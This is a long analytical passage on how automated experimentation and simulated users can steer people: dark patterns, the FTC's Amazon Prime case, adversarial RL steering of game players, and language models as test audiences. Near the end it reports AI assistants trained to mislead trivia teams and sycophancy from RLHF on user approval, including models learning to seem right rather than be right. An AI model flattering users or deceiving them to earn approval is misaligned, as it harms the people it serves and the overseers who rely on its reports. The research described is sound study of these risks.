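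Two decisions can also agree even when most of the effect has disappeared between them. Pinterest's notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later, and a manager looking only at the direction of the effect would have made the same decision both times. Two months may also be too early to check. By then, people would have completed three-quarters of their adjustment at the pace the experts gave for social media, but only about half or less at Pandora's pace.

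Another problem is that the people who dislike a change most may leave. Simionato and colleagues simulate a streaming service that inserts ads between streams. Clicks per user rise in the first week and eventually return almost to normal among those who stay, but the total value to the company falls because so many users have left. The researchers built these departures into the simulation, so it shows only that a company averaging over active users could overlook them.

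The Netflix figure is therefore good evidence that ordinary product tests rarely mislead the company about its own interests. It is much weaker evidence about manipulation, because satisfied and manipulated users both keep watching. Telling them apart would require another measure, such as asking people later whether they regret the time they spent.

### Teaching people to recognise the trick

People develop ad blindness without being taught, but employers try to speed up learning about phishing, the use of emails that imitate a trusted sender to steal passwords or data. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested such training at UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system. The researchers randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to different kinds of training or to none, and sent them ten simulated phishing campaigns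 over eight months. Employees in the training groups who fell for a fake email landed on a page with a lesson.

The trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained employees'. How recently someone had taken the mandatory annual security course made no detectable difference.

The content of the email mattered far more than the training. About 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on one about a supposed change to the vacation policy. An attacker who tries several emails and keeps the best one can raise the click rate by many times more than this training lowers it. This is a simple case of the mismatch, and it doesn't require fast search, since ten attempts in eight months were enough to find an effective lure.

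About three-quarters of visits to the training pages lasted a minute or less, so the trial doesn't show that people are unable to learn. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fall for later phishing emails, but they had chosen to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with.

Lessons about misinformation have shown clearer effects, but these can fade. Psychologists call the approach inoculation because it exposes people to a weakened form of a misleading technique so that they'll recognise it later. *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) tested this with *Bad News*, a game in which players use common tricks to spread fake news. A control group played *Tetris*, and both groups then rated the reliability of headlines, some of which used those tricks.

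The *Bad News* players rated the misleading headlines as less reliable. In one experiment with 151 people, the researchers retested participants at regular intervals and the effect lasted at least three months. In a second, with 194 people and no regular retests, the effect was no longer statistically significant after two months. The retests may have worked as practice, though a third experiment found no sign that people had merely memorised the answers.

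This result is more encouraging about transfer than the phishing trial, because players learned techniques that they could recognise in many different headlines. But without practice the lesson fades within two months, which is no longer than it takes to run four ordinary A/B tests in sequence. The ratings also measure only whether players notice manipulation. Someone who rates a headline as unreliable in a survey may still click on it when it appears between messages from friends.

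### When people get used to warnings

People get better at recognizing manipulation with practice, but repetition can also leave them less protected, as it did the students in the app-store experiment. In another experiment in the same paper, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues recorded people's brain activity and eye movements while they viewed security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined over the week, although it recovered at least partly between days.

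People can begin to tune out a warning within days, while ad blindness on Google's pages took weeks or months to develop. The comparison is loose, because paying attention to a picture in a laboratory differs from clicking on an ad. Still, it suggests that warning designers face the same problem as ad designers and probably have less time to deal with it. A browser maker has to vary the look of its warnings and show them rarely enough that people keep paying attention, while an advertiser under commercial pressure has less reason to limit how often its ads appear.

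### Enjoying a chatbot less and wanting it more

Repeated exposure weakens people's response to ads and warnings, but companion chatbots may be different. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) presented research by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. In the studies that followed people over time, participants sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

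*Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (2025), by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, describes randomised trials with 3,532 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot regularly for a month. The researchers controlled how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship by using a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. Adding more or less of it let them give different people different "doses" of the same trait.

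Relationship-seeking chatbots lost some of their appeal over the month, as one would expect from habituation, while signs of attachment grew. The conversations had no discernible benefit for participants' psychological or social health.

Someone who notices that she enjoys the conversations less has learned something true about the product, but this did not stop attachment from growing. More time would not necessarily help her, since attachment grew throughout the study. A month is too short to show whether it would eventually level off or reverse, as the effect of clickbait did at Facebook. But a month is longer than most A/B tests, and a company that measured only how much people wanted to come back would count the growing attachment as a success.

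Users became most attached to chatbots that were moderate in seeking a relationship. Those that pushed hardest produced less attachment, so a user who watches for obvious neediness or flattery would be looking for the wrong sign. A company could find the moderate version without understanding why it works, by trying several strengths on different groups of users and keeping the one that brought the most people back.

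## Whether noticing a deceptive interface protects the user

Most attempts to steer people online use buttons and boxes, which are easier to study than a month of conversation with a chatbot. A researcher can show someone a screen, ask whether anything on it is a trick, and see what the person clicks. A dark pattern is an interface design that uses deception, obstruction or pressure to steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. In *UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them*, Di Geronimo, Braz and colleagues (2020) looked for five types of dark pattern, defined earlier by Gray and colleagues, in 240 popular free Android apps.

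| Type | How it works | Example from the apps |
|---|---|---|
| Nagging | Interrupts people with a request | A pop-up that asks for a rating in the middle of a task |
| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it needs to be | An account that people can open in the app but not delete |
| Sneaking | Hides or disguises something that matters to the choice | A shopping app that adds insurance to the basket by default |
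| Interface interference | Makes one option easier to see or choose | A highlighted "Get my location" button next to a plain option to skip |
| Forced action | Demands something in return for access | A game that makes players watch an advertisement to continue |

The researchers used each app for ten minutes and found at least one dark pattern in 95% of the apps, with an average of 7.4 per app. They used a broad definition, counting any design that seemed to favour the app over the user, even if its designer might only have wanted to save people time, so the total includes many rating pop-ups.

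A dark pattern can succeed because people don't see it, because they see it but don't think it affects them, or because they know it affects them and go along anyway. Learning to notice faster would help in the first case and perhaps the second, but would do little in the third.

### Do people see it?

Di Geronimo's team showed 589 people 30-second recordings of three apps, two of which contained dark patterns. Viewers rated each app and could explain their rating. Of the 366 who did, only 7% mentioned anything like a dark pattern. The researchers then asked directly whether viewers had spotted a malicious design, meaning one that tricks or manipulates people. For the two apps with dark patterns, 25% of the answers were yes, 20% were "not sure" and 55% were no.

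Even the 25% overstates how often viewers spotted the dark pattern. When the researchers later revealed it, viewers who had answered "yes" or "not sure" said in only about a quarter of cases that it was the one they had meant. Those cases made up 11% of all answers, and another 19% matched partly. Only 5% of viewers reported a malicious design in the Lego game, so they weren't just guessing. They did worst on the insurance in the shopping basket, which 14% reported, though it would have raised their bill.

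Viewers did better on the second app, once they knew what the researchers would ask. This suggests that some of them already had the knowledge but weren't using it.

People also spot more dark patterns when someone tells them to look. Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021), in *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, surveyed 406 people chosen to match the UK population in age, gender and ethnic origin. Each saw ten screens for 10 to 40 seconds, nine of them with dark patterns, and had to describe anything that might influence their behaviour. Fifty-nine percent identified the trick on at least five of the nine. People under 40 found more than older people, and those with no education beyond high school found fewer.

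### Do they know it works on them?

After the test, the researchers explained each trick and asked participants whether it was likely to influence them, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The results for six of the nine screens show that participants' noticing a trick was only loosely related to their thinking it was likely to influence them.

| Screen | Fully identified the trick | Average self-rated influence |
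|---|---|---|
| Hotel page with "only 2 rooms left" | 84% | 0.39 |
| Refusal button reading "No thanks, I like wearing lame clothes" | 71% | −0.85 |
| Next episode of a series starts by itself | 49% | 0.72 |
| Booking form with confusing opt-out wording | 40% | −0.14 |
| Account page that plays down the option to delete | 16% | 0.36 |
| One "I agree" button covering both terms and advertising cookies | 14% | 0.36 |

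Most people recognised the insult as a tactic and thought it wouldn't influence them. Even more people recognised the hotel's warning as a tactic, but on average they thought it probably would influence them. One plausible reason is that an insult stops working once people recognise it, while a traveller who recognises a sales tactic still doesn't know whether the room will be gone tomorrow. Noticing that "I agree" is the only button can't help, because anyone who wants the service has to press it.

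Participants also worried more about manipulative websites influencing people in general (an average of 0.60 on the same kind of scale) than about being influenced themselves (−0.29).

The survey's evidence for its best-known conclusion, that awareness doesn't protect people, is weaker than it sounds. It measured awareness as agreement that the design of websites can influence one's own choices. Someone who agrees with that will naturally also say that particular designs influence her, so the survey was unlikely to detect a protective effect. The ability to spot specific tricks is a better measure, and participants who spotted more of them reported less influence. Each additional trick identified was associated with a total influence score 0.58 points lower, on a scale from −18 to 18. By that estimate, someone who found all nine would score about 5 points below someone who found none.

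That difference is modest, and it rests on people's opinions of themselves. People who are proud of spotting tricks may also overrate their ability to resist them.

### Do they resist?

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured what people did when offered a paid identity-theft protection plan. Participants believed their own money was at stake, according to *Dark Patterns*, a University of Chicago Law School article on the research. No one paid, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

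In the experiment that Di Geronimo and colleagues summarise, one group got a neutral offer, and 11% accepted it. A second group got a mild dark pattern, a choice between "Accept (recommended)" and "Other options", where they could eventually refuse, and 26% accepted. A third group got an aggressive version, which made people who tried to decline read more about identity theft and wait ten seconds, and 42% accepted.

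If the sign-up rate for the neutral offer reflects how many people wanted the plan, the design produced more than half of the sign-ups in the mild group and about three-quarters in the aggressive group. But most people who would have refused the neutral offer also refused under either design. Of every 89 such people, about 15 signed up with the mild design and about 31 with the aggressive one.

The aggressive design annoyed people much more than the mild one did. So people can be well aware of being pushed and still give in more often than people who face a gentler push. The aggressive design also pushed harder, so this doesn't mean that noticing made them more compliant. To isolate the effect of noticing, an experimenter would have to keep the design fixed and warn only half the participants.

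Newer studies add some evidence that people learn. *SusBench* (2025), which tests how easily dark patterns fool AI agents that operate websites, also included interviews with human participants. These participants often acted without reading, which is enough for a pre-ticked box to work. Yet one said they had become more cautious about such boxes over time, and another closed every pop-up by instinct, "even if it's good for me". Like ad blindness, that habit also applies to pop-ups people have never seen before.

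Resistance to false urgency may spread in the same way. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues cite work by Shaw, who found that travel websites had used scarcity messages so heavily that people ignored them on other kinds of websites too. If resistance does transfer like this, a designer would not overcome it by changing only the wording.

Teaching can also help, at least at first. *Mind the Dark* (2025) showed children three scenes from the game *Dragon City*, including one with a crying, caged dragon that players could free by buying gems with real money. After a lesson on dark patterns, the children recognised the tactics better and were less unsure how to respond. However, they were answering questions about the game rather than playing it, and the study compared their answers before and after a single lesson, so it can't show how long the effect lasts.

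*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) points out that participants in cookie banner experiments may agree to share data because they trust the researchers to protect it. It also cites a warning that many samples are small and that years of banners with no real choice have trained people to click "accept". People with that habit may click it regardless of the banner's design, which would make the design seem harmless.

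### How customers joined and left Amazon Prime

The best-documented case outside the laboratory is Amazon Prime, a subscription that combines fast delivery with video and other services. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sued Amazon over Prime. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), Prime cost $14.99 a month and brought in $25 billion a year in fees, and Amazon judged the department running Prime by how many subscribers the service had.

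The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) describes a page that a shopper could reach on her way to pay for a book. It had a large orange button reading "Get FREE Same-Day Delivery". Clicking the button enrolled her in Prime, even if she then decided against the book, and Amazon charged the card it had on file, either at once or after a free trial. In the court's example, the only way past the page without joining was a text link that read "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery".

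Amazon varied this page over time and personalised it using the customer's earlier behaviour and basket contents, but the basic technique changed much less than the details. In the complaint's examples, the button offered "FREE Two-Day Shipping" in May 2018 and "FREE Two-Day Delivery" in February 2020. A customer who had understood the first version would have understood the second too.

Many people who joined Prime by accident had little chance to understand what had happened, because the mistake took so long to show. They might see nothing until the free trial ended, and then only one more Amazon charge on a card statement. People who clicked on Microsoft's misleading mail button, by contrast, saw the wrong page within seconds.

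Customers who did notice still had to cancel the membership. Amazon's online cancellation process, one of several ways to cancel, was known internally as "Iliad" and took three pages. The button on the first page read "Cancel My Benefits" but only led to the second, which offered cheaper or different plans. Customers using this process had to click again on the third page to end the membership. One internal document described the project's goal as improving Amazon's "ability to retain members who attempt to cancel".

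### What Amazon knew

The FTC alleges that Amazon's managers had known about accidental sign-ups for years. In 2018 an executive ordered a "deep dive" into them. A 2019 memo listed customers' problems, including that they "sign up without knowing they did". At a meeting on 17 June 2019, according to the complaint, another executive told staff to leave the problem alone unless they could solve it without losing subscribers. In December 2020 managers reversed changes that would have reduced accidental sign-ups because, according to a memo, making the process clearer would cause a "shock" to business performance.

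One employee complained that colleagues celebrated a new headline colour while "we are not even telling customers what they are signing up for". Staff also studied the cancellation process and developed simpler versions, which the executives did not adopt.

Amazon disputed much of this. Several employees testified that few people joined by accident, and the company pointed to a team it had set up to reduce shoppers' frustrations. The three executives the FTC sued testified that they did not consider the designs deceptive. The court left open what they had understood, and the case ended before a jury could decide. After the settlement, Amazon's spokesman said the company and its executives had "always followed the law", according to PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations*.

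### Eleven years from design to settlement

Most of the dates below come from the court's orders and the FTC's filings. Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* adds the first formal demand for information and the leak to the press.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The sign-up process begins to break the law, according to the FTC |
| 2016 | The cancellation process begins to break the law, according to the FTC |
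| March 2021 | The FTC formally demands information about both |
| March 2022 | The news site Insider receives internal Amazon documents |
| October 2022 | Amazon shortens the US checkout process and relabels the first cancellation button "Continue to Cancel" |
| March 2023 | Amazon cuts online cancellation in the US from three pages to two |
| 21 June 2023 | The FTC sues |
| May 2024 | The court refuses to dismiss the case |
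| 17 September 2025 | The court rules that Amazon broke the law on disclosure |
| 25 September 2025 | Amazon settles on the fourth day of the trial |

By the FTC's dates, about nine years passed between the first unlawful sign-up page and the lawsuit, and about eleven before the settlement. Those figures include the years before the agency started asking questions. The FTC sued 27 months after its first demand and got a settlement 27 months after that. A team running one two-week test at a time could complete about 117 tests in those four and a half years.

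Amazon may have caused some of the delay. According to Legal Dive, a legal news site, the FTC accused the company of proposing search terms and employees' files that it knew would miss the most damaging documents. The agency said it understood why it had received so few of those documents only after the press published some of them.

Investigators did get results before the lawsuit. The court's order attributes the shorter cancellation process, which came two years after the first demand, to pressure from regulators. The effect of such pressure can be local. Amazon introduced the new button label in 2021 after the European Commission raised concerns, but American customers kept seeing the old one until October 2022.

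The law was slow, but the court's ruling applied to every version of the page at once, an advantage individual customers didn't have. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires a seller to disclose all the important terms of an automatically renewing subscription before collecting billing details. The stipulated order that settled the case records the finding that Amazon collected those details first. Changing a headline or button colour doesn't fix that fault, so the court's finding applies almost completely to other versions, at least those that share it.

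Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). The total equals about 37 days of Prime fees at the rate in the complaint. A fairer comparison would use only the fees from people who never meant to join, but their share is redacted in the public version of the complaint. Amazon must also offer a clearly labelled "decline" option and keep detailed records of successive versions, according to the National Law Review.

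Customers waited even longer for refunds. The automatic refunds covered certain sign-ups from June 2019 onwards, although the FTC considered the process unlawful from five years earlier. They were at first capped at $51, a little over three months of membership. Lake reports in *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers* that a revised order raised the cap to $200 and made all remaining payments automatic. The FTC (2026) announced additional payments on 17 September 2026.

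Fast iteration explains little of this. Amazon could keep the same deceptive design for years because many of the people it misled did not know they had been misled, and those who found out could not change the page for anyone else.

### Why mild designs may survive a penalty on complaints

Annoyance seems to be one of the main cues that alert people to a trick. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues cite a study by Bhoot and colleagues in which the more frustrating people found a dark pattern, the more readily they identified it. When the interface was attractive, they felt less frustrated and hardly noticed attempts to manipulate them. A mild design such as "Accept (recommended)" removes this cue because it looks like ordinary advice and doesn't block or delay the user.

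Some mild tricks work by leaving something out, and people can notice an omission only if they know what should have been there. Others are so common that people no longer see them as choices, which is how Bongard-Blanchy's team explains why people often miss pre-ticked boxes and forced consent. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less-educated people were significantly more likely to be influenced, so the customers whom a trick affects most may not be the ones who complain.

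None of these experiments let a system choose the design, so their implications for automated search are inferred. Suppose a company tells a system to maximise sign-ups minus c times the number of complaints, where c is the number of sign-ups that one complaint offsets. This example uses the sign-up rates from the identity-theft experiment and invented complaint rates, with the mild design drawing no more complaints than the neutral one.

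| Design | Sign-ups per 1,000 people | Complaints per 1,000 people (invented) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 110 | 5 | 110 − 5c |
| Mild | 260 | 5 | 260 − 5c |
| Aggressive | 420 | 85 | 420 − 85c |

The system picks the aggressive design if the penalty c is below 2 and the mild one if c is above 2, however large c becomes. It never picks the neutral design, because that design incurs the same penalty as the mild one. If the mild design drew 10 complaints instead of 5, the system would pick the neutral one, but only once c passed 30. A company that raised the penalty only until the obvious abuses stopped would probably leave it well below 30.

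The system would not need to be told to hide anything, and a human team with the same target could reach the same result. Speed matters mainly because a faster search can find more designs that raise sign-ups without raising complaints.

This argument depends on what the company measures. Complaints don't count people who don't know they have a subscription, and a low cancellation rate may only mean that cancelling is difficult. It would be better to ask a random sample of new subscribers whether they know they have joined, and to subtract those who don't from the count of sign-ups. Amazon seems to have had such figures. It asked departing customers why they were leaving, and many answered that they had never meant to join. The FTC alleges that in September 2020, three months before managers reversed the clearer designs, the company estimated how many current subscribers were unaware of their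 membership.

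## An algorithm that learned to steer people by practising on a simulated one

A company can avoid most of the wait for live users to respond by searching on a model of them. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built an algorithm that learned to steer players of simple computer games by practising on a neural network that imitated them. In principle they could have trained it directly on people, but they called this "unfeasible" because people respond slowly and the training needs a very large number of samples.

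### From records of play to a frozen adversary

Dezfouli and colleagues used records of people playing a game normally to train a recurrent neural network to predict each player's next choice. Such a network keeps a running summary of the game so far, so its predictions can depend on the player's whole history of choices and rewards. A small network was enough, with 10 units for the main game and even fewer for the other two.

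Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had already found that networks of this kind predict people's choices better than standard learning models. In their experiment, healthy people were less likely to repeat a choice straight after it earned them a snack. Q-learning, the usual model, predicted the opposite because it estimates the reward from each option and favours the one with the higher estimate.

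The team then froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train a second algorithm, the adversary, to control it. Before each turn of the main game, the adversary used the network's summary to set which choices would be rewarded. The adversary received its own numerical reward whenever the simulated player picked the option the researchers wanted.

The adversary practised far more than it could have with people. For the main game, the researchers trained it with 18 different settings, checked each version at nine points and ran 2,000 simulated games per check, a total of 324,000 games just to choose the best version. They paid real players a flat fee of 40 cents, so the same checks on people would have cost about $130,000 in fees, not counting training.

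Finally, the adversary played against new people without further training. In these games the network only followed each person's play and kept the summary up to date, making no choices itself, so that the adversary could react.

### Hiding rewards where players won't look

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to find out how well researchers can steer choices, and the main game comes from that competition. A player picks one of two options 100 times. After each pick she learns whether it earned a small reward, but not whether the other option would have. The designer wants her to favour one option, the target, but has to place exactly 25 rewards on each. Even if the designer fixes all the rewards in advance, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place them.

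Dezfouli and colleagues trained the simulated player on data from 484 people and then tested the adversary on 157 others. On average, these players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from people with no preference.

In simulated games, the adversary first rewarded the target option several times in a row. Once the player was likely to keep choosing the target, the adversary placed rewards on the other option, where the player wouldn't see them. It also rewarded only some of the target choices, which saved rewards for later without changing the player's behaviour much. If the player switched away, it rewarded the target more often for a while to bring the player back. Some simulated players tried the other option, got nothing and tended to return to the target on the next turn, so the adversary put a reward on the other option just as they left it.

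Suppose a player picks the target 70 times and finds 20 of its rewards, and picks the other option 30 times and finds 5. To her, the target seems to pay 29% of the time and the other option 17%, although each carries a reward on exactly 25 of the 100 turns. It is reasonable for her to prefer the target given the evidence she saw, but the system determined that evidence, as with the glossy products in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

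The steering does little harm in this game. Someone who picks the target every time collects 25 rewards, the same number a person choosing at random would get on average.

### Provoking mistakes and exploiting trust

The researchers used the same method in two other games. One tested whether people can hold back a response. Players had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol, which appeared on 90% of 350 turns, and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the symbols and got no information about how each player was doing. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary placed more of the rare symbols late in the game, when people slip more often, but still spread them out. A cluster at the end would probably have put players on alert.

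In the trust game, the player was an investor who received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible as the trustee, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned more than a trustee that repaid at random. The method also works for fair goals, since another adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, left a smaller gap between them than the random trustee did.

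Dezfouli and colleagues do not report asking players what they noticed, so the experiments show that the steering worked but not that it went unnoticed. In the two-option game, a player could hardly have discovered the hidden rewards from her own results. An investor can see repayments shrinking and send less, but when she sees that the last repayment is zero, the game is over and she can no longer respond.

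### How much the simulation added

The simulated player chose the adversary's target 76.4% of the time, compared with 70% for real people. The researchers suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those who supplied the training data. They also warn that a network trained on ordinary play may predict badly when an adversary pushes players into situations that are rare in its training data.

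Practising on a poor simulation can be almost useless. An adversary trained on Q-learning players got the simulated human to choose the target only 58.1% of the time, and one trained on the simulated human got Q-learning players to choose it 55.2% of the time.

A hand-written algorithm did about as well as the trained adversary in the two-option game. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe the algorithm, their entry in Dan and Loewenstein's competition, in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. The algorithm first rewarded every second pick of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, so that players could discover a pattern. If a player tried the other option, the pattern stopped until she committed to the target again. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time. The experiment was separate from the adversary's, but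 it used the same rules and also recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

The algorithm's designers got the idea from watching colleagues play earlier versions. According to their account, *Behind RaCaS*, the colleagues kept saying things like "I think I've figured out the logic." The designers decided that the feeling of understanding might itself attract people, and built the algorithm around it. Players who spotted the pattern were right that it existed, but by following it they did what the designers wanted. This evidence is anecdotal, since players in the competition weren't asked what they had noticed.

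Players who divided their picks fairly evenly between the two options found 28 rewards on average, while the rest found 24.6. The algorithm had left many of the other option's rewards until the final turns, when only players who were still trying both options would find them.

In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, the competition's organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), conclude instead that mathematical models of choice shaped behaviour better than psychological intuition did. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) credits the best result to a model called CATIE, which combines several tendencies, such as repeating one's last choice and following trends. The conclusions probably differ because CATIE won among schedules fixed in advance, while the hand-written algorithm reacted to each player and beat every other entry, fixed or reactive.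 The algorithm's designers also entered a fixed schedule based on intuition, which reached about 64% and was not significantly worse than the best fixed one.

In this game, practising on a simulated person has not produced a clearly stronger effect than a designer's good idea, but it does mean the designer doesn't need to have one. Dezfouli's team used much the same procedure in all three games, changing little more than the data and the goal.

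The games are also very different from most real decisions. Players had no stake in either option beyond a cent per reward, and the researchers set each adversary's goal in advance. The experiments don't show that the method could change a settled opinion. Dezfouli, who worked at the Australian science agency CSIRO, called the research "theoretical" but its implications "potentially quite staggering" in an agency statement (CSIRO, 2021).

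A newer experiment, *Learning to Lie*, is closer to ordinary work with AI. Teams of three people answered trivia questions with an AI assistant, not knowing that it was trying to make them fail. The assistant chose how to mislead them using a model of how their trust in it changed. The researchers tried one model from the existing literature and another fitted to data, and the assistant harmed the teams' performance with both.

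### Looking for steering in behaviour logs

An auditor with many players' records might be able to detect this kind of steering even if players can't detect it from their own results. Six years after the original experiments, George, Iyer and colleagues reanalysed the two-option and space-bar games in *Attractor Inversion* and proposed a way for an auditor to detect the steering.

Researchers fit a network with only four units to a person's choices and find its fixed point, the preference it settles at if the person keeps picking one option and getting nothing. In ordinary play of the two-option game, the fixed point was −0.24, which as log-odds is about a 44% chance of picking the option again. With the adversary in control, it was +1.11, or about 75%, so the players had come to prefer an option even when it gave no reward. An auditor could calculate this number for each user from the company's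 logs and flag users whose number had moved outside the normal range.

The analysis classes 36% of subjects as resistant. These people were already nearly indifferent between the options, so their resistance doesn't necessarily mean they noticed the manipulation. People's baseline behaviour also predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. George and colleagues want to use this to identify people at risk before any manipulation starts, but a company could use the same calculation to choose its targets.

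The audit would give outsiders some of the pooled data that individual users lack, but it needs the company's logs and a reliable record of how people behave when nobody is steering them. Laboratory games provide that record because the researchers control the rewards. On a shopping site, a customer may keep buying a product she likes for reasons the log doesn't contain, and that could look like the result of steering.

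### Language models as a test audience

Each network in these experiments can play only one game, but a language model can read any headline or sales pitch. A company could therefore use a language model as a test audience for almost any message, much as developers use simulated users to train chatbots.

In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) checked such predictions against real A/B tests from Upworthy, a news site that tested thousands of headlines between 2013 and 2015. They took 2,892 pairs of headlines for the same article in which one had clearly won more clicks. They asked some language models to pick the winner and trained others on the results of earlier tests.

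| Method | Winners picked correctly |
|---|---|
| Small language model, asked | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model, asked | 72.1% |
| Simple text classifier, trained on earlier tests | about 75% |
| Very small language model, trained on earlier tests | 83.2% |
| Small language model, trained on earlier tests | about 87% |

Training on what readers had done mattered more than model size. Headlines with a question mark tended to lose in the real tests, but the small model rated them higher until it was trained on clicks. Opus correctly predicted that question marks would hurt but underestimated by how much. A company with years of test results can therefore build a much better simulated audience than an outsider can get by asking a leading chatbot.

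The 87% applies to pairs with a clear winner. When the same model had to pick the best headline from a set averaging about four, it was right 47% of the time. Accuracy also varied with the behaviour being predicted. For likes on 200 new short videos, a trained model was right 78% of the time and one that was simply asked for a prediction was right 58% of the time, when both also had information about the pictures. For watch time, the trained model was right about 56% of the time, little better than guessing. For news clicks, an untrained model given the reader's history did as well as a trained one.

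### Often the right direction, less often the right size

Language models can often predict the direction of an experiment's effect. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that in work by Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects across many social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), simulated groups matched the direction of the human effect in five of six comparisons.

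The size of an effect is harder to reproduce. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) found that models reproduced several effects on how accurate people judged claims to be, but not consistently at the size seen in humans. Jung and An cite a review of more than 100 simulation studies that reached a similar conclusion.

A simulated audience can also give realistic answers while mispredicting a message's effect. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used language models to simulate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment that tested 11 messages and exercises in 62 countries. The models' answers were almost as close to people's real answers as the predictions of simple regressions fitted to human data. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 percentage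 points on average, twice the regressions' error. Showing the models examples from similar people made their answers more realistic but usually made the estimated effects less accurate.

The errors were largest in predicting what people did. Among real participants, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with taking action (0.11), while in one model's simulated data the correlation was 0.39. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite, that model's predicted attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but its predicted actions followed no clear pattern. A designer relying on it might choose a message that changes opinions without increasing sales. All three models were small and are now old, so current ones may do better.

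Simulated people may also be too easy to persuade. Jung and An cite a 2026 study in which simulated customers voiced only half the resistance of real people who had decided not to buy. If a system practised on such customers, its tactics could seem more effective than they are, and it could learn little about handling refusals.

Even so, a designer who is only choosing which messages to test doesn't need accurate effect sizes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas would work, and a simulation correctly sorts 80% of the good ideas and 80% of the useless ones. The company then runs live tests on the 80 good ideas and 180 useless ones that pass, so it runs 260 tests instead of 1,000, and 31% of them test a good idea instead of 10%. These accuracy figures are invented, though Jung and An cite two 2026 papers in which simulated users agreed with the direction of past A/B tests 70 to 80% of the time. This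 would free a lot of testing capacity at a platform like Kuaishou, where AI workers produced ideas faster than they could find room to test them.

A simulation also goes out of date when people learn. Jung and An's models don't account for the same reader seeing many similar headlines, so they could keep recommending a style after readers had tired of it. When predictions fail, Dezfouli and colleagues suggest collecting new data from people, retraining the simulated person and repeating the process. The computer can do its part of each cycle quickly, but the simulation can't reflect a change in people until it has happened and the company has recorded it.

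## What happens when language models are trained on clicks and approval

Real users rate chatbots' answers every day, so the companies that run them don't need to simulate an audience. In April 2025 OpenAI added these ratings to the training of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and released a version so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had not intended this behaviour, which researchers call sycophancy. The term means agreeing with users, flattering them or approving of what they did when an honest adviser wouldn't.

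### How approval becomes a reward

A chatbot's model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is a search, like a series of A/B tests, except that training changes the model itself instead of picking between finished versions. A habit that earned approval in some conversations can therefore turn up in millions of others.

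People can't score every answer, so companies commonly collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the answers, and most of the search takes place without a person watching. It plays the same role as the simulated player in Dezfouli and colleagues' games.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things: whether an answer is right, whether a person with a few minutes to check it thinks it is right, and whether the reward model predicts that the person will approve. Training directly raises only the predicted approval. It makes answers more accurate only to the extent that people can tell right answers from wrong ones.

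A hypothetical example shows how much training on approval can reward convincing wrong answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters approve 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so overall approval is 60%. If the wrong answers become more convincing and raters approve 65% of them, overall approval rises to 72.5% with no gain in accuracy. To reach the same approval through accuracy alone, the model would have to get about 81% of its answers right. Learning to sound right may well be easier than improving accuracy that much, and it would earn the same reward.

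OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

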